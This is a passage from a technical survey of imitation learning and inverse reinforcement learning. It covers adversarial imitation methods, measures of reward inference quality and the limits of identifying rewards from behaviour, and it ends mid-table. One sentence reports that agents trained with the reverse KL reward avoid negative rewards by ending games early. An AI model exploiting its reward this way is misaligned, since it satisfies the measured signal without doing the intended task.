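Ke and colleagues' larger experiments are weaker evidence because the demonstrators had only one way of doing each task. Training also got stuck so often that the team mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, asked why adversarial methods beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. The forward KL divergence splits into two parts:

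$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)}_{\text{states}}+\underbrace{\sum_s\rho_E(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}_{\text{actions}}.$$

Cloning minimises only the second part of the forward divergence. A method that minimised all of it should do about as badly as cloning if the direction of the divergence explains the advantage, and about as well as a method that minimises the reverse divergence if matching the states explains it.

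Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the three methods on four simulated robots. They ran each setting three times and spent similar effort tuning each method. The table gives the average return with 4 and with 32 demonstrations.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −62 / 872 | 82 / 147 | 1,804 / 726 | 1,435 / 2,253 |
| Reverse KL | 8,043 / 8,347 | 6,024 / 5,984 | 3,979 / 4,433 | 3,393 / 3,425 |
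| Forward KL | 7,924 / 8,302 | 6,607 / 6,365 | 4,297 / 4,807 | 3,379 / 3,428 |

Adversarial training with either divergence performs much better than cloning, and the choice of divergence makes little difference, which supports the explanation based on states. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of practice, because both adversarial methods ran in the simulator during training and cloning did not. It also doesn't test Ke and colleagues' argument. Testing that would require demonstrators with several distinct ways of doing the task.

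A more recent comparison, *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), got different results. It gave every method the same settings and 16 runs, and changed only the rule that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. The forward KL rule did poorly on simulated robots and small video games. Chirra and colleagues suspect that its unbounded penalties destabilise training, and individual tuning may have hidden this problem in the 2019 comparison. The reverse KL rule did well on the robots but poorly on the games, probably because its rewards are mostly negative and an agent can avoid them by ending the game early.

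Chirra and colleagues then had a language model propose 200 new rules and kept the one whose policy came closest to the demonstrations. With $x=\ln(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, it is

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big).$$

On the game used for the search, the rule reduced the distance to the demonstrations by 20% compared with Ho and Ermon's method, and it did better on most of the measures in other environments. The rule doesn't correspond to any valid divergence of the form $D_f$. A reward can therefore be engineered to train a good imitator without describing what the demonstrator wants.

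### Test functions and long tasks

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) instead groups imitation methods by their test functions. If the class $\mathcal F$ of test functions includes the true reward, the learner's loss is at most the largest gap $\epsilon$ per step, or $T\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. The loss can grow quadratically with $T$ when a test only compares actions in the demonstrator's states.

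In the 1,000-step task beside the pit, the learner's action error is 1%, but its occupancy differs from the demonstrator's about 90% of the time. A test function that marks the pit therefore detects the failure directly. The disadvantage is that measuring this difference requires running the learner in the environment.

Test functions can also take account of how far apart two behaviours are. Suppose one robot's hand follows the demonstrated path one millimetre to the side, and another's follows it one metre to the side. Neither path overlaps with the original, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.693 for both. Limiting how steeply the test functions may change gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. It would be one millimetre for the first robot and one metre for the second. Chirra and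 colleagues used this distance for scoring. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such measures because they stay informative when the distributions barely overlap. However, they require choosing how to measure distance, which brings back the problem of units from feature matching.

### When the actions are hidden

Without the demonstrator's actions, one can still compare how often the two policies visit each state. Matching these frequencies is enough to match the value if the reward depends only on the state, but it isn't enough to match behaviour. For example, two people who start at random points on a circular path and walk in opposite directions visit every point equally often. The errand example has only one decision state, so every learner passes this test.

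*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) therefore compares pairs of successive states, which distinguishes the two walkers. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) notes that a reward on successive states still can't separate two actions that have the same effect. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) found that training was also prone to numerical instability when they minimised these divergences without the demonstrator's actions.

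### Estimates from a few trajectories

All of these measures compare the learner with a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. A three-day record of the commuter has a one-in-four chance of containing only one of the shops. If that shop is the bakery, the learner who goes there every day matches the record perfectly, while the commuter's own policy has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.216 from the record and an infinite reverse KL divergence.

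The problem is worse in large environments because most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon point out that an exact match would prevent the learner from visiting these pairs, simply for lack of data. A discriminator with limited flexibility avoids this by treating similar pairs alike.

But the estimated divergence then depends on the discriminator as well as on the two policies. Ke and colleagues show that a limited discriminator gives a lower bound, and in their small tests the estimates for the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences were often well below the true values. A discriminator that is too flexible can overestimate the divergence, because two recordings of continuous movement almost never share an exact point. It can memorise which points belong to which recording and produce an estimate near 0.693 even if both came from the same policy. Scoring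 it on trajectories withheld from training exposes the memorisation.

According to Ke and colleagues, no finite sample gives a useful upper bound on the reverse KL divergence without further assumptions, because the demonstrator might never do something that the learner does rarely. Gaps over a fixed class of test functions are easier to estimate because they are differences between averages, and Swamy and colleagues note that one can often calculate the uncertainty in those averages.

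### What happens to the reward at a perfect match

If training succeeds completely, the learner's occupancy $\rho_\pi$ equals the demonstrator's occupancy $\rho_E$, and the best discriminator is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)=\tfrac12$ for every state-action pair that either of them visits. The cost $\ln D$ is then the same for all these pairs, and a constant cost makes all policies equally good. A perfect match therefore shows that the policy reproduces the demonstrated behaviour, but it doesn't provide a useful reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

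Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because the discriminator's output then depends on the learner's current mistakes. With $-\ln D$ as the reward, the best discriminator against the uniform learner gives 1.10 for each single stop and 0 for the other two options. Against the learner who always goes to the bakery, it gives 0.41 for the bakery and an infinite reward for the newsagent, although the commuter likes both equally.

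Fu and colleagues' method, known as AIRL, is the reverse KL method in Ghasemipour and colleagues' comparison. It keeps a reward by building the learner's policy into the discriminator. Here $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the *demonstrator*:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

At a perfect match $D$ is still ½, but this now requires $e^{f(s,a)}=\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so the function $f$ retains information:

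$$f(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The last step assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta=1$ and the soft values from maximum entropy. The difference $Q-V$ is called the advantage. If the commuter followed this model, $f$ would be −0.862 for each single stop, −1.862 for no stop and −9.862 for both, each of which is the true reward minus 1.862. The commuter in the record, however, only makes single stops, so the discriminator receives no examples of the other two options and $f$ can take any value for them.

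The errand example involves a single choice with no later steps, so the advantage and the reward differ only by a constant. In longer tasks, the advantage also includes what the action leads to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the advantage is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which an observer could estimate without adversarial training. Rawat and Rust give the same formula for a reward that only re-describes the behaviour.

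AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward $g$ and a correction $h$ for the value of the states before and after the action:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a certain result, the advantage is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. It has the same form, so $g=r$ and $h=V$ is a solution. The lecture note proves that it is the only one, apart from added constants, under four conditions:

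- The true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. If $g$ could also depend on the action, it could compensate for any choice of $h$.
- Each action has a certain result. Otherwise $f$ varies with where the action happened to lead, while the demonstrator's action probability doesn't.
- Every state can follow some other state, and the possible transitions link all states together closely enough. In separate groups of states, $h$ could be off by a different constant in each.
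- Training reaches an exact match, and the discriminator can represent the solution.

Fu and colleagues report recovering the true reward in small artificial problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. They also retrained learners on the inferred reward in altered environments, which tests it in a way that matching occupancy can't.

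## Comparing values

Unlike a divergence between state distributions, value shows what a difference in behaviour costs. But every value belongs to one policy and one reward, and researchers combine the two in several ways that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Policy under test | Reward used | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse learning error | the learner's | the true reward | the true reward and the environment |
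| Non-compatibility | the demonstrator's | the inferred reward | the demonstrations and the environment |
| Worst-case loss | the learner's | every reward that is still plausible | the environment and a set of plausible rewards, or a probability for each |

Here, $V_r(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, averaged over the starting states, and $V_r^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach under $r$.

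### The learner's loss under the true reward

Very different rewards can lead to similar behaviour, so a direct comparison of reward functions can mislead. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, credit Choi and Kim with the alternative of comparing the values of the resulting policies. The inverse learning error is

$$\big\|V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi}\big\|_p,$$

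where $\hat\pi$ is the induced policy and each $V$ is a list of values under the true reward, one for each state. With $p=1$ the error is the sum of the absolute differences, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest of them. The expected value difference averages over the starting states instead, and usually compares the learner with the best possible policy:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\hat\pi)=V^*_{r_{\text{true}}}-V_{r_{\text{true}}}(\hat\pi).$$

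In the errand example, the commuter earns 1 per day, the maximum possible. The learner who takes all four options equally often loses 2.5, and the learner who alternates between no stops and two stops loses 5. Planning with the additive reward leads to two stops every day and a loss of 9.

Both values have to come from the true reward. If the inferred reward is five times the true one, its best policy has a value of 5 under the inferred reward, but that policy still makes one stop a day and loses no value under the true reward.

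The two formulas can disagree when the demonstrator makes mistakes. A commuter who follows Boltzmann choice with $\beta=1$ earns about 0.84 per day, while a learner who goes to the bakery every day earns 1. The expected value difference is 0, but the inverse learning error is 0.16 even though the learner does better than the commuter.

Value avoids the main fault of action agreement, which counts a step into the pit beside the narrow passage as just one wrong action among many. The loss splits into the costs of individual actions:

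$$V_r^*-V_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

The bracket is the value lost by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and $\rho_\pi$ is how often the learner takes that action in that state. A learner who takes all options equally often loses ¼ · 1 for going straight home and ¼ · 9 for making two stops, a total of 2.5. A fatal action counts for all the value it loses, even if it is wrong in only one state, and a choice between equally good actions loses no value.

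In the sailing test, the likelihood method of Ratia and colleagues had no loss in value with any of the three ways of computing the derivative, although its agreement with the demonstrator varied between 93.87% and 94.53%. Another method with agreement in that range had a loss of about 405.

Arora and Doshi point out that the loss is also zero when the two policies differ but are both optimal. Suppose a method infers a "bakery-only" reward of 0 for no stop, 1 for the bakery, 0 for the newsagent and −8 for both. The best policy under this reward is to visit the bakery every day, which loses nothing under the true reward. Yet the inferred reward gives newspapers no value, even though the commuter buys one every other day.

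Shahryari and Doshi used the inverse learning error in simulations where a robot has to learn the routine of a drone guarding a corridor from the sound of its propellers. Their method considers all the trajectories that could have produced the sound, weighted by probability. A simpler method picks the most likely state and action at each moment and treats the result as what happened. As they added noise, their method had a lower error than the simpler one. They could calculate the error because they had written the drone's reward themselves, using one feature for moving forward and one for turning around.

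In tests with physical robots, they counted successes instead. An intruder had 30 minutes to learn a patroller's routine and reach a goal unseen. It succeeded in seven of ten runs with their method, four with the simpler method, and one when it set off at a random time.

The main limit of this measure is that it requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to validate a method on problems where they chose the reward, but not to validate an inference about a person. Substituting the inferred reward for the true one doesn't solve this, because the induced policy is optimal under the inferred reward by construction. The expected value difference would always be zero, however wrong the inferred reward was.

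### The demonstrator's shortfall under the inferred reward

The inferred reward can still provide a test if the policy being judged is the demonstrator's. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, define the "(non)compatibility" of a reward as the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value under it:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=V_r^*-V_r(\pi_E).$$

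In one example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup. The person's true values are 1, 0.99 and −1, so they always choose the muffin. A reward of 0.99, 1 and −1 puts the cake slightly ahead and has a shortfall of 0.01. A reward of −1, −1 and 1, which favours the soup, has a shortfall of 2. A test that only checks whether the demonstrator is optimal under a given reward would reject both rewards without distinguishing between them.

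In the errand example, this measure and the learner's loss rank the candidates differently:

| Inferred reward | Best policy under it | Learner's loss under the true reward | Commuter's shortfall under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | one stop, either shop | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | one stop, either shop | 0 | 0 |
| Bakery-only | bakery every day | **0** | **½** |
| Additive | both stops every day | 9 | 1 |
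| Zero | anything | **0 to 9** | **0** |

Under the additive reward, the commuter earns 1 of a possible 2. The bakery-only reward, which caused no loss, now has a shortfall because the commuter keeps choosing an option worth nothing under it. But the zero reward has no shortfall, and neither does the swapped reward. Lazzati and colleagues accept the second problem as unavoidable. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a shortfall of only 0.01, since someone who always eats muffins provides no evidence about soup.

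A shortfall measured on a scale is also easier to estimate than a yes-or-no answer about whether the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states with two actions each, and a reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. A demonstrator who always takes the first action is optimal, but one who takes the second action in a single state is not, so an observer who wants a yes-or-no answer has to check every state. The shortfall is 0 for the first demonstrator and 0.001 for the second, so an observer who misses the exceptional state misjudges the shortfall by only 0.001.

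Lazzati and colleagues propose a method that estimates $V_r(\pi_E)$ by averaging the reward that the demonstrations collect, and $V_r^*$ by exploring the environment. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. For a fixed list of rewards and tasks of $H$ steps, the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows with $H^2/\epsilon^2$ and with the logarithm of the number of rewards, but not with the number of states. The amount of exploration does depend on the number of states, unless known features describe both the rewards and the transitions. Lazzati and colleagues prove these results but don't test the method in experiments.

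Exploration matters because the best value under a reward may depend on actions that the demonstrator never takes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give a two-step example. At the start, one action leads to a poor state, and the other leads either to that state or to a good one. If the observer has only recordings of the first action, the shortfall could be 0 or 1, and even infinitely many recordings wouldn't show which. The paper therefore replaces the single shortfall with a range, from the lowest to the highest over all environments that agree with the data.

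It also extends the measure to demonstrators who are known to be imperfect. If the observer believes that the demonstrator's loss lies between $L$ and $U$, the score is the distance from the shortfall to that interval:

$$\min_{x\in[L,U]}\Big|\big(V_r^*-V_r(\pi_E)\big)-x\Big|.$$

This belief can determine the result. An observer who thinks the commuter loses between 0.5 and 1.5 per day gives the additive reward a perfect score of 0 and the true reward a score of 0.5.

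### Keeping out empty answers

The zero reward passes the shortfall test because it makes every policy equally good. Scaling a reward down also reduces the shortfall without changing any preference. For example, dividing the additive reward by 100 reduces the commuter's shortfall from 1 to 0.01.

One remedy is to fix the size of the reward. Ratia and colleagues, for example, require the feature weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward and prevents the reward from being shrunk. But if a feature has the same value everywhere, all the weight can go to that feature, and the resulting constant reward is as uninformative as the zero reward.

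Another remedy is to divide instead of subtracting. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues consider the ratio

$$\mathcal F(r)=\frac{V_r(\pi_E)}{V_r^*}$$

for rewards that are never negative, and set it to 0 when the best value is 0. The zero reward then gets the worst possible score, and multiplying a reward by a constant has no effect. Adding a constant does have an effect, however. The additive reward scores ½, but if every option is worth 10 more, it scores 11/12. A reward of 1 everywhere gets a perfect score.

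The appendix also proves that no graded measure based on these two values alone can ignore both kinds of change. Subtracting the smaller value from both and dividing the results by the gap between them turns any two unequal values into 1 and 0. A measure that ignores these steps must therefore give the same score to every pair in which the best value is higher than the demonstrator's, so it can show that there is a shortfall but not how large it is.

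A third value gets around this. With the value of a random policy as a reference point, the score becomes

$$\frac{V_r^*-V_r(\pi_E)}{V_r^*-V_r(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

Scaling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change this fraction. The commuter scores 0 under the true reward, 0.18 under the bakery-only reward and 1 under the additive reward. A score of 1 means that, under that reward, the commuter does no better than someone choosing at random. The fraction is 0/0 for the zero reward and any other constant reward, which shows that they are empty. The swapped reward isn't empty, but it still scores 0 because it is wrong only about options that the commuter never takes.

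Even a reward that isn't empty and has no shortfall can be a bad target for training. Lazzati and colleagues first note that policies other than the demonstrator's may be optimal under that reward but do badly under the true one. Excluding such ties isn't enough, because in practice training usually stops at a nearly optimal policy. Suppose an inferred reward gives 0 for no stop, 1 for each single stop and 0.99 for both. The commuter's choices are optimal, but a learner who makes two stops every day is within 0.01 of the best value and loses 9 under the true reward. To rule this out, every nearly optimal policy under the inferred reward would have to visit states and take actions about as often as the demonstrator does.

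### The worst loss over all plausible rewards

If the demonstrations leave several rewards open, a cautious learner can choose a policy that does well under all of them. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, describe this as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make it look worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ \big(w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big).$$

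The set $W$ contains all nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so the method requires knowing in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. The demonstrator's policy guarantees a result of 0. A positive result means that the learner beats the demonstrator under every reward in the set, which feature matching isn't designed to achieve.

With the two recorded features of the errand example, the learner does best by making both stops every day. Its features are then (1, 1) instead of the commuter's (½, ½), an advantage of ½ whatever the weights are. This guarantee is correct for every reward in $W$, but the policy loses 9 under the true reward, which is not in $W$. Adding a third feature that is −1 on days with two stops and 0 otherwise brings the true reward into the set, apart from its scale. Making two stops every day then has a worst-case result of −1, and the best policy is the commuter's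 own.

The feature-matching method that Ratia and colleagues ran on the sailing problem is an algorithm for this game. Its return was −395.45, −15,440.31 or −16,814.30, depending on how they calculated the feature totals, compared with the demonstrator's −11.76. In the last two cases it didn't converge to the right solution, and they left the reasons to further research. A worst-case guarantee for the game's solution is of little use if the algorithm doesn't find that solution.

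The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because it gives a barely credible reward as much influence as a very likely one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, weight rewards by their probability. Bayes' rule combines a prior, which is the probability of each reward before the observations, with the likelihood of the demonstrations $\mathcal D$. The result is a posterior, the probability of each reward given the data. The bound on a policy's loss is then the smallest number $z$ that the loss stays within with probability $\alpha$:

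$$\min\Big\{z:\ P\big(V_r^*-V_r(\pi)\le z\ \big|\ \mathcal D\big)\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

In practice, a computer draws many rewards from the posterior, calculates the policy's loss under each and sorts the losses. An additional margin accounts for the limited number of draws.

Suppose the observer has seen five days with one stop each, assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta=1$, and initially considers the true, swapped, additive and zero rewards equally likely. The true and swapped rewards then have a probability of 48% each, the zero reward 3% and the additive reward 1%. The losses of five possible learners are:

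| Learner's policy | True | Swapped | Additive | Zero | Worst case | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery every day | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **0** |
| All four options equally often | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No stop or both, half each | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both stops every day | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| No stop, every day | **1** | **9** | 2 | 0 | 9 | **9** |

For the learner who goes to the bakery every day, the 95% bound is lower than the worst case because it excludes the unlikely additive reward. For the learner who always goes straight home, the bound is 9 although the actual loss is 1. This high bound correctly reflects the observer's uncertainty, because the observer can't rule out the swapped reward from any number of days with one stop each.

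Brown and Niekum tested their bound on grid navigation and simulated driving. It was tighter and more accurate than a bound based on feature counts, and it needed several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. Unlike the inverse learning error, it doesn't require knowing the true reward. But the accuracy of the stated probability depends on the prior and the behaviour model. If the true reward isn't among the candidates, a low bound can be wrong, as the guarantee from the game was with two features.

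### Value-based metrics in sample-complexity theory

Researchers who study how much data inverse reinforcement learning needs also use values, but they often compare the same policy under two rewards. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, define

$$d^{\pi}(r,r')=\max_{h}\ \mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi}\big|V_h^{\pi}(s_h;r)-V_h^{\pi}(s_h;r')\big|,$$

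where $V_h^\pi(s_h;r)$ is the value still to come from step $h$ onwards. The average is over the states that $\pi$ actually reaches, whereas some earlier metrics also required accuracy in states that no policy can reach. A stricter version, $d^{\text{all}}$, takes the largest distance over all policies.

The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the choice of policy. The commuter earns 1 per day under both the true and the additive reward, so $d^\pi$ for the commuter's policy is 0. But two stops a day are worth −8 under the true reward and 2 under the additive one, so $d^{\text{all}}$ is 10. The distance between the true and swapped rewards is also 0 for the commuter's policy, but 8 over all policies.

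A small $d^\pi$ is therefore not enough to make planning with an inferred reward $\hat r$ safe. Zhao and colleagues add the condition that $\hat r$ never exceeds the true reward $r$. If $\pi$ is optimal under $r$, $\hat\pi$ is optimal under $\hat r$, and $d^\pi(r,\hat r)\le\epsilon$, then

$$V_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V_{\hat r}(\pi)\;\ge\;V_r(\pi)-\epsilon.$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ never overestimates a policy's value, the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$, and the third because the two rewards give $\pi$ nearly the same value. The learner therefore loses at most $\epsilon$. The additive reward violates the condition because it values two stops at 2 instead of −8.

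To meet the condition, their algorithms subtract a penalty from the estimated reward wherever data are scarce. If the learner can explore and ask what the demonstrator would do, reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ in the stricter metric takes at most on the order of $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ runs, ignoring logarithmic factors and for small enough $\epsilon$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The metric is also harder to satisfy than an earlier one for the same setting. The earlier metric assigns distance 0 to some pairs of problems whose rewards are at distance 1 in the new metric.

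Lazzati and colleagues point out that this guarantee can't ensure that the method finds the demonstrator's reward. Zhao and colleagues' method estimates a formula that produces a reward only once someone specifies the value of each state and how much worse each avoided action is. In the errand example, entering a penalty of 1 for no stop and 9 for two stops gives the true reward, and entering 9 and 1 gives the swapped one. The guarantee covers the formula's accuracy for any numbers entered, but the demonstrations don't show which numbers are the commuter's. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably output one reward close to the true one in $d^{\text{all}}$, even if it knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy exactly.

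## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Lazzati and colleagues' impossibility result reflects a general limit. A criterion that evaluates a reward only by the behaviour that reward predicts must give the same score to all rewards that predict the same behaviour. Which rewards predict the same behaviour depends on how the demonstrator chooses and on the environments in which the observer watches.

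### The feasible reward set

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal.

Suppose that the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state and that the demonstrator takes action $a_1$ everywhere. (Renaming the actions turns any deterministic policy into this form.) Let the matrix $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities of action $a$. The demonstrator's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The current state pays the same whatever the demonstrator does, so $a_1$ is a best action exactly when the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

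$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

For example, suppose the commuter spends a day off at home or in a café and can move between them every hour. The commuter always goes to the café and stays there. If an hour at home is worth $x$ and an hour in the café is worth $y$, the condition reduces to $y \ge x$. The café could be worth slightly more than home, a thousand times more, or exactly the same.

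Ng and Russell suggested choosing the feasible reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from other policies. This gives a definite answer, but that answer comes from the selection rule rather than the demonstrations.

In the errand example, the reward depends on the action. A reward is feasible if the commuter has no shortfall under it, which means that the two single stops are worth the same and neither of the other options is worth more than a single stop.

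### Three changes that preserve every preference

Some feasible rewards have only the best policy in common, while others produce the same ranking of all policies. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve this full ranking.

The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping moves payoff between time steps. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

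$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy.

Suppose the commuter walks from the office to a park and then home, and rewards are not discounted. The first leg has a reward of 0 and the second 10. Giving the park a potential of 4, and the office and home potentials of 0, changes these rewards to $0+4=4$ and $10-4=6$. The total is still 10. If another way home from the park had a reward of 7, it now has 3, which is still 3 less than the usual way. An observer therefore can't tell from the commuter's behaviour whether they enjoy the walk to the park or only put up with it to get to the second leg.

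In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step is also a form of shaping, with the same potential in every state. In a task that ends, the potential has to be zero at the end point, so a bonus for every step can change which behaviour is best by making it worthwhile to delay finishing.

The third change, redistribution over next states, applies when an action has random results. It keeps the average reward of each action and changes how that average is divided among the results. Suppose the commuter takes a bus that is on time nine days out of ten, and compare three rewards:

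| | On time | Late | Average when 9 in 10 are on time | Average when 5 in 10 are on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates being late | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| Doesn't mind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enjoys being late | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

With the usual service, all three rewards make the bus worth 1, so they lead to the same choices between the bus and anything else.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. In the errand example, doubling the true reward and adding 10 gives 10 for no stop, 12 for each single stop and −6 for both, which preserves the ranking. No such combination turns the true reward into the swapped reward, because the swapped reward ranks two stops above none.

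### What a perfect demonstrator reveals

A perfect optimiser reveals less than this ranking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. They prove that the demonstrator's policy shows which actions are best in each state and nothing more. A reward $R'$ fits the policy whenever there is some function $\Psi$ of the state for which

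$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big]\;\le\;\Psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions and only for those. Here $\Psi$ acts as a new set of values. The observer can choose it freely, along with how far each avoided action falls short, just as in Zhao and colleagues' formula.

A demonstrator who breaks ties the same way every time reveals even less. If the commuter always chose the bakery, nobody could tell whether the newsagent was just as good or much worse.

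Recorded trajectories also don't show what the demonstrator would do in states the policy never visits. If the commuter never enters a certain alley, an observer can put a reward of 1,000 at its far end and still match the trajectories, as long as a penalty at the entrance is large enough to keep the alley unattractive.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an optimal agent's choices don't vary smoothly with the reward. Changing the value of two stops from −8 to −80 has no effect on an optimal commuter's choices, but if the bakery becomes slightly better than the newsagent, the commuter stops visiting the newsagent entirely.

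### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

Cao and colleagues then consider the maximum entropy demonstrator. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the amount of noise, which the observer knows. The demonstrator's advantage is then $Q(s,a)-V(s)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. Replacing $Q$ with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

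They prove that for every function $v$, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has $v$ as the demonstrator's value function. These are the only rewards that produce the policy. Rawat and Rust's logarithm recipe is the case where $v$ is zero everywhere.

Counting the unknowns explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. The errand example has one decision with four options, so a Boltzmann commuter's choices determine three differences in reward but not the constant added to all four rewards.

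Economists had reached the same conclusion earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002).

The terms with $v$ in the formula are potential shaping, averaged over the next states. The reward can no longer be rescaled, because the noise is known and a larger reward would mean fewer mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Boltzmann choice with ordinary Q-values, which is that the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Both preserve the ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that, with a correct behaviour model and unlimited data, a method based on either kind of noise is certain to find a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Trajectories also contain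 no information about transitions that the demonstrator can't reach, so they leave the reward for those transitions undetermined.

The condition of "unlimited data" can require more observations than anyone could collect. With $\beta=5$, the commuter would make two stops about once in $7 \times 10^{19}$ days. In theory, one could infer from the choices that two stops are worth −8, but nobody will ever observe enough days to do so.

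Economists often remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang's example is a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, in which the cost of a new engine is fixed in the model rather than estimated. In the errand example, the observer could set the reward of "no stop" to 0. A commuter with $\beta=1$ makes each single stop $e\approx2.7$ times as often as no stop, so each single stop must be worth 1.

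Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can express. But if the anchor's true reward varies between states, the inferred reward is a shaped version of the true one. The shaping doesn't change behaviour in the observed environment, but it can lead to wrong predictions in other environments.

### Two environments or two discount factors

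An observer can narrow down the reward further by watching people with the same reward in different circumstances. In the café example, suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and compare a reward of 1 for every hour that begins in the café with a reward of 0.9 for every hour that ends there. Shaping with a potential of 1 for the café turns the first into the second:

| | Stay at home | Go to the café | Stay in the café | Go home |
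|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the hour begins in the café | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from shaping | 0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 0.9 if the hour ends in the café | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

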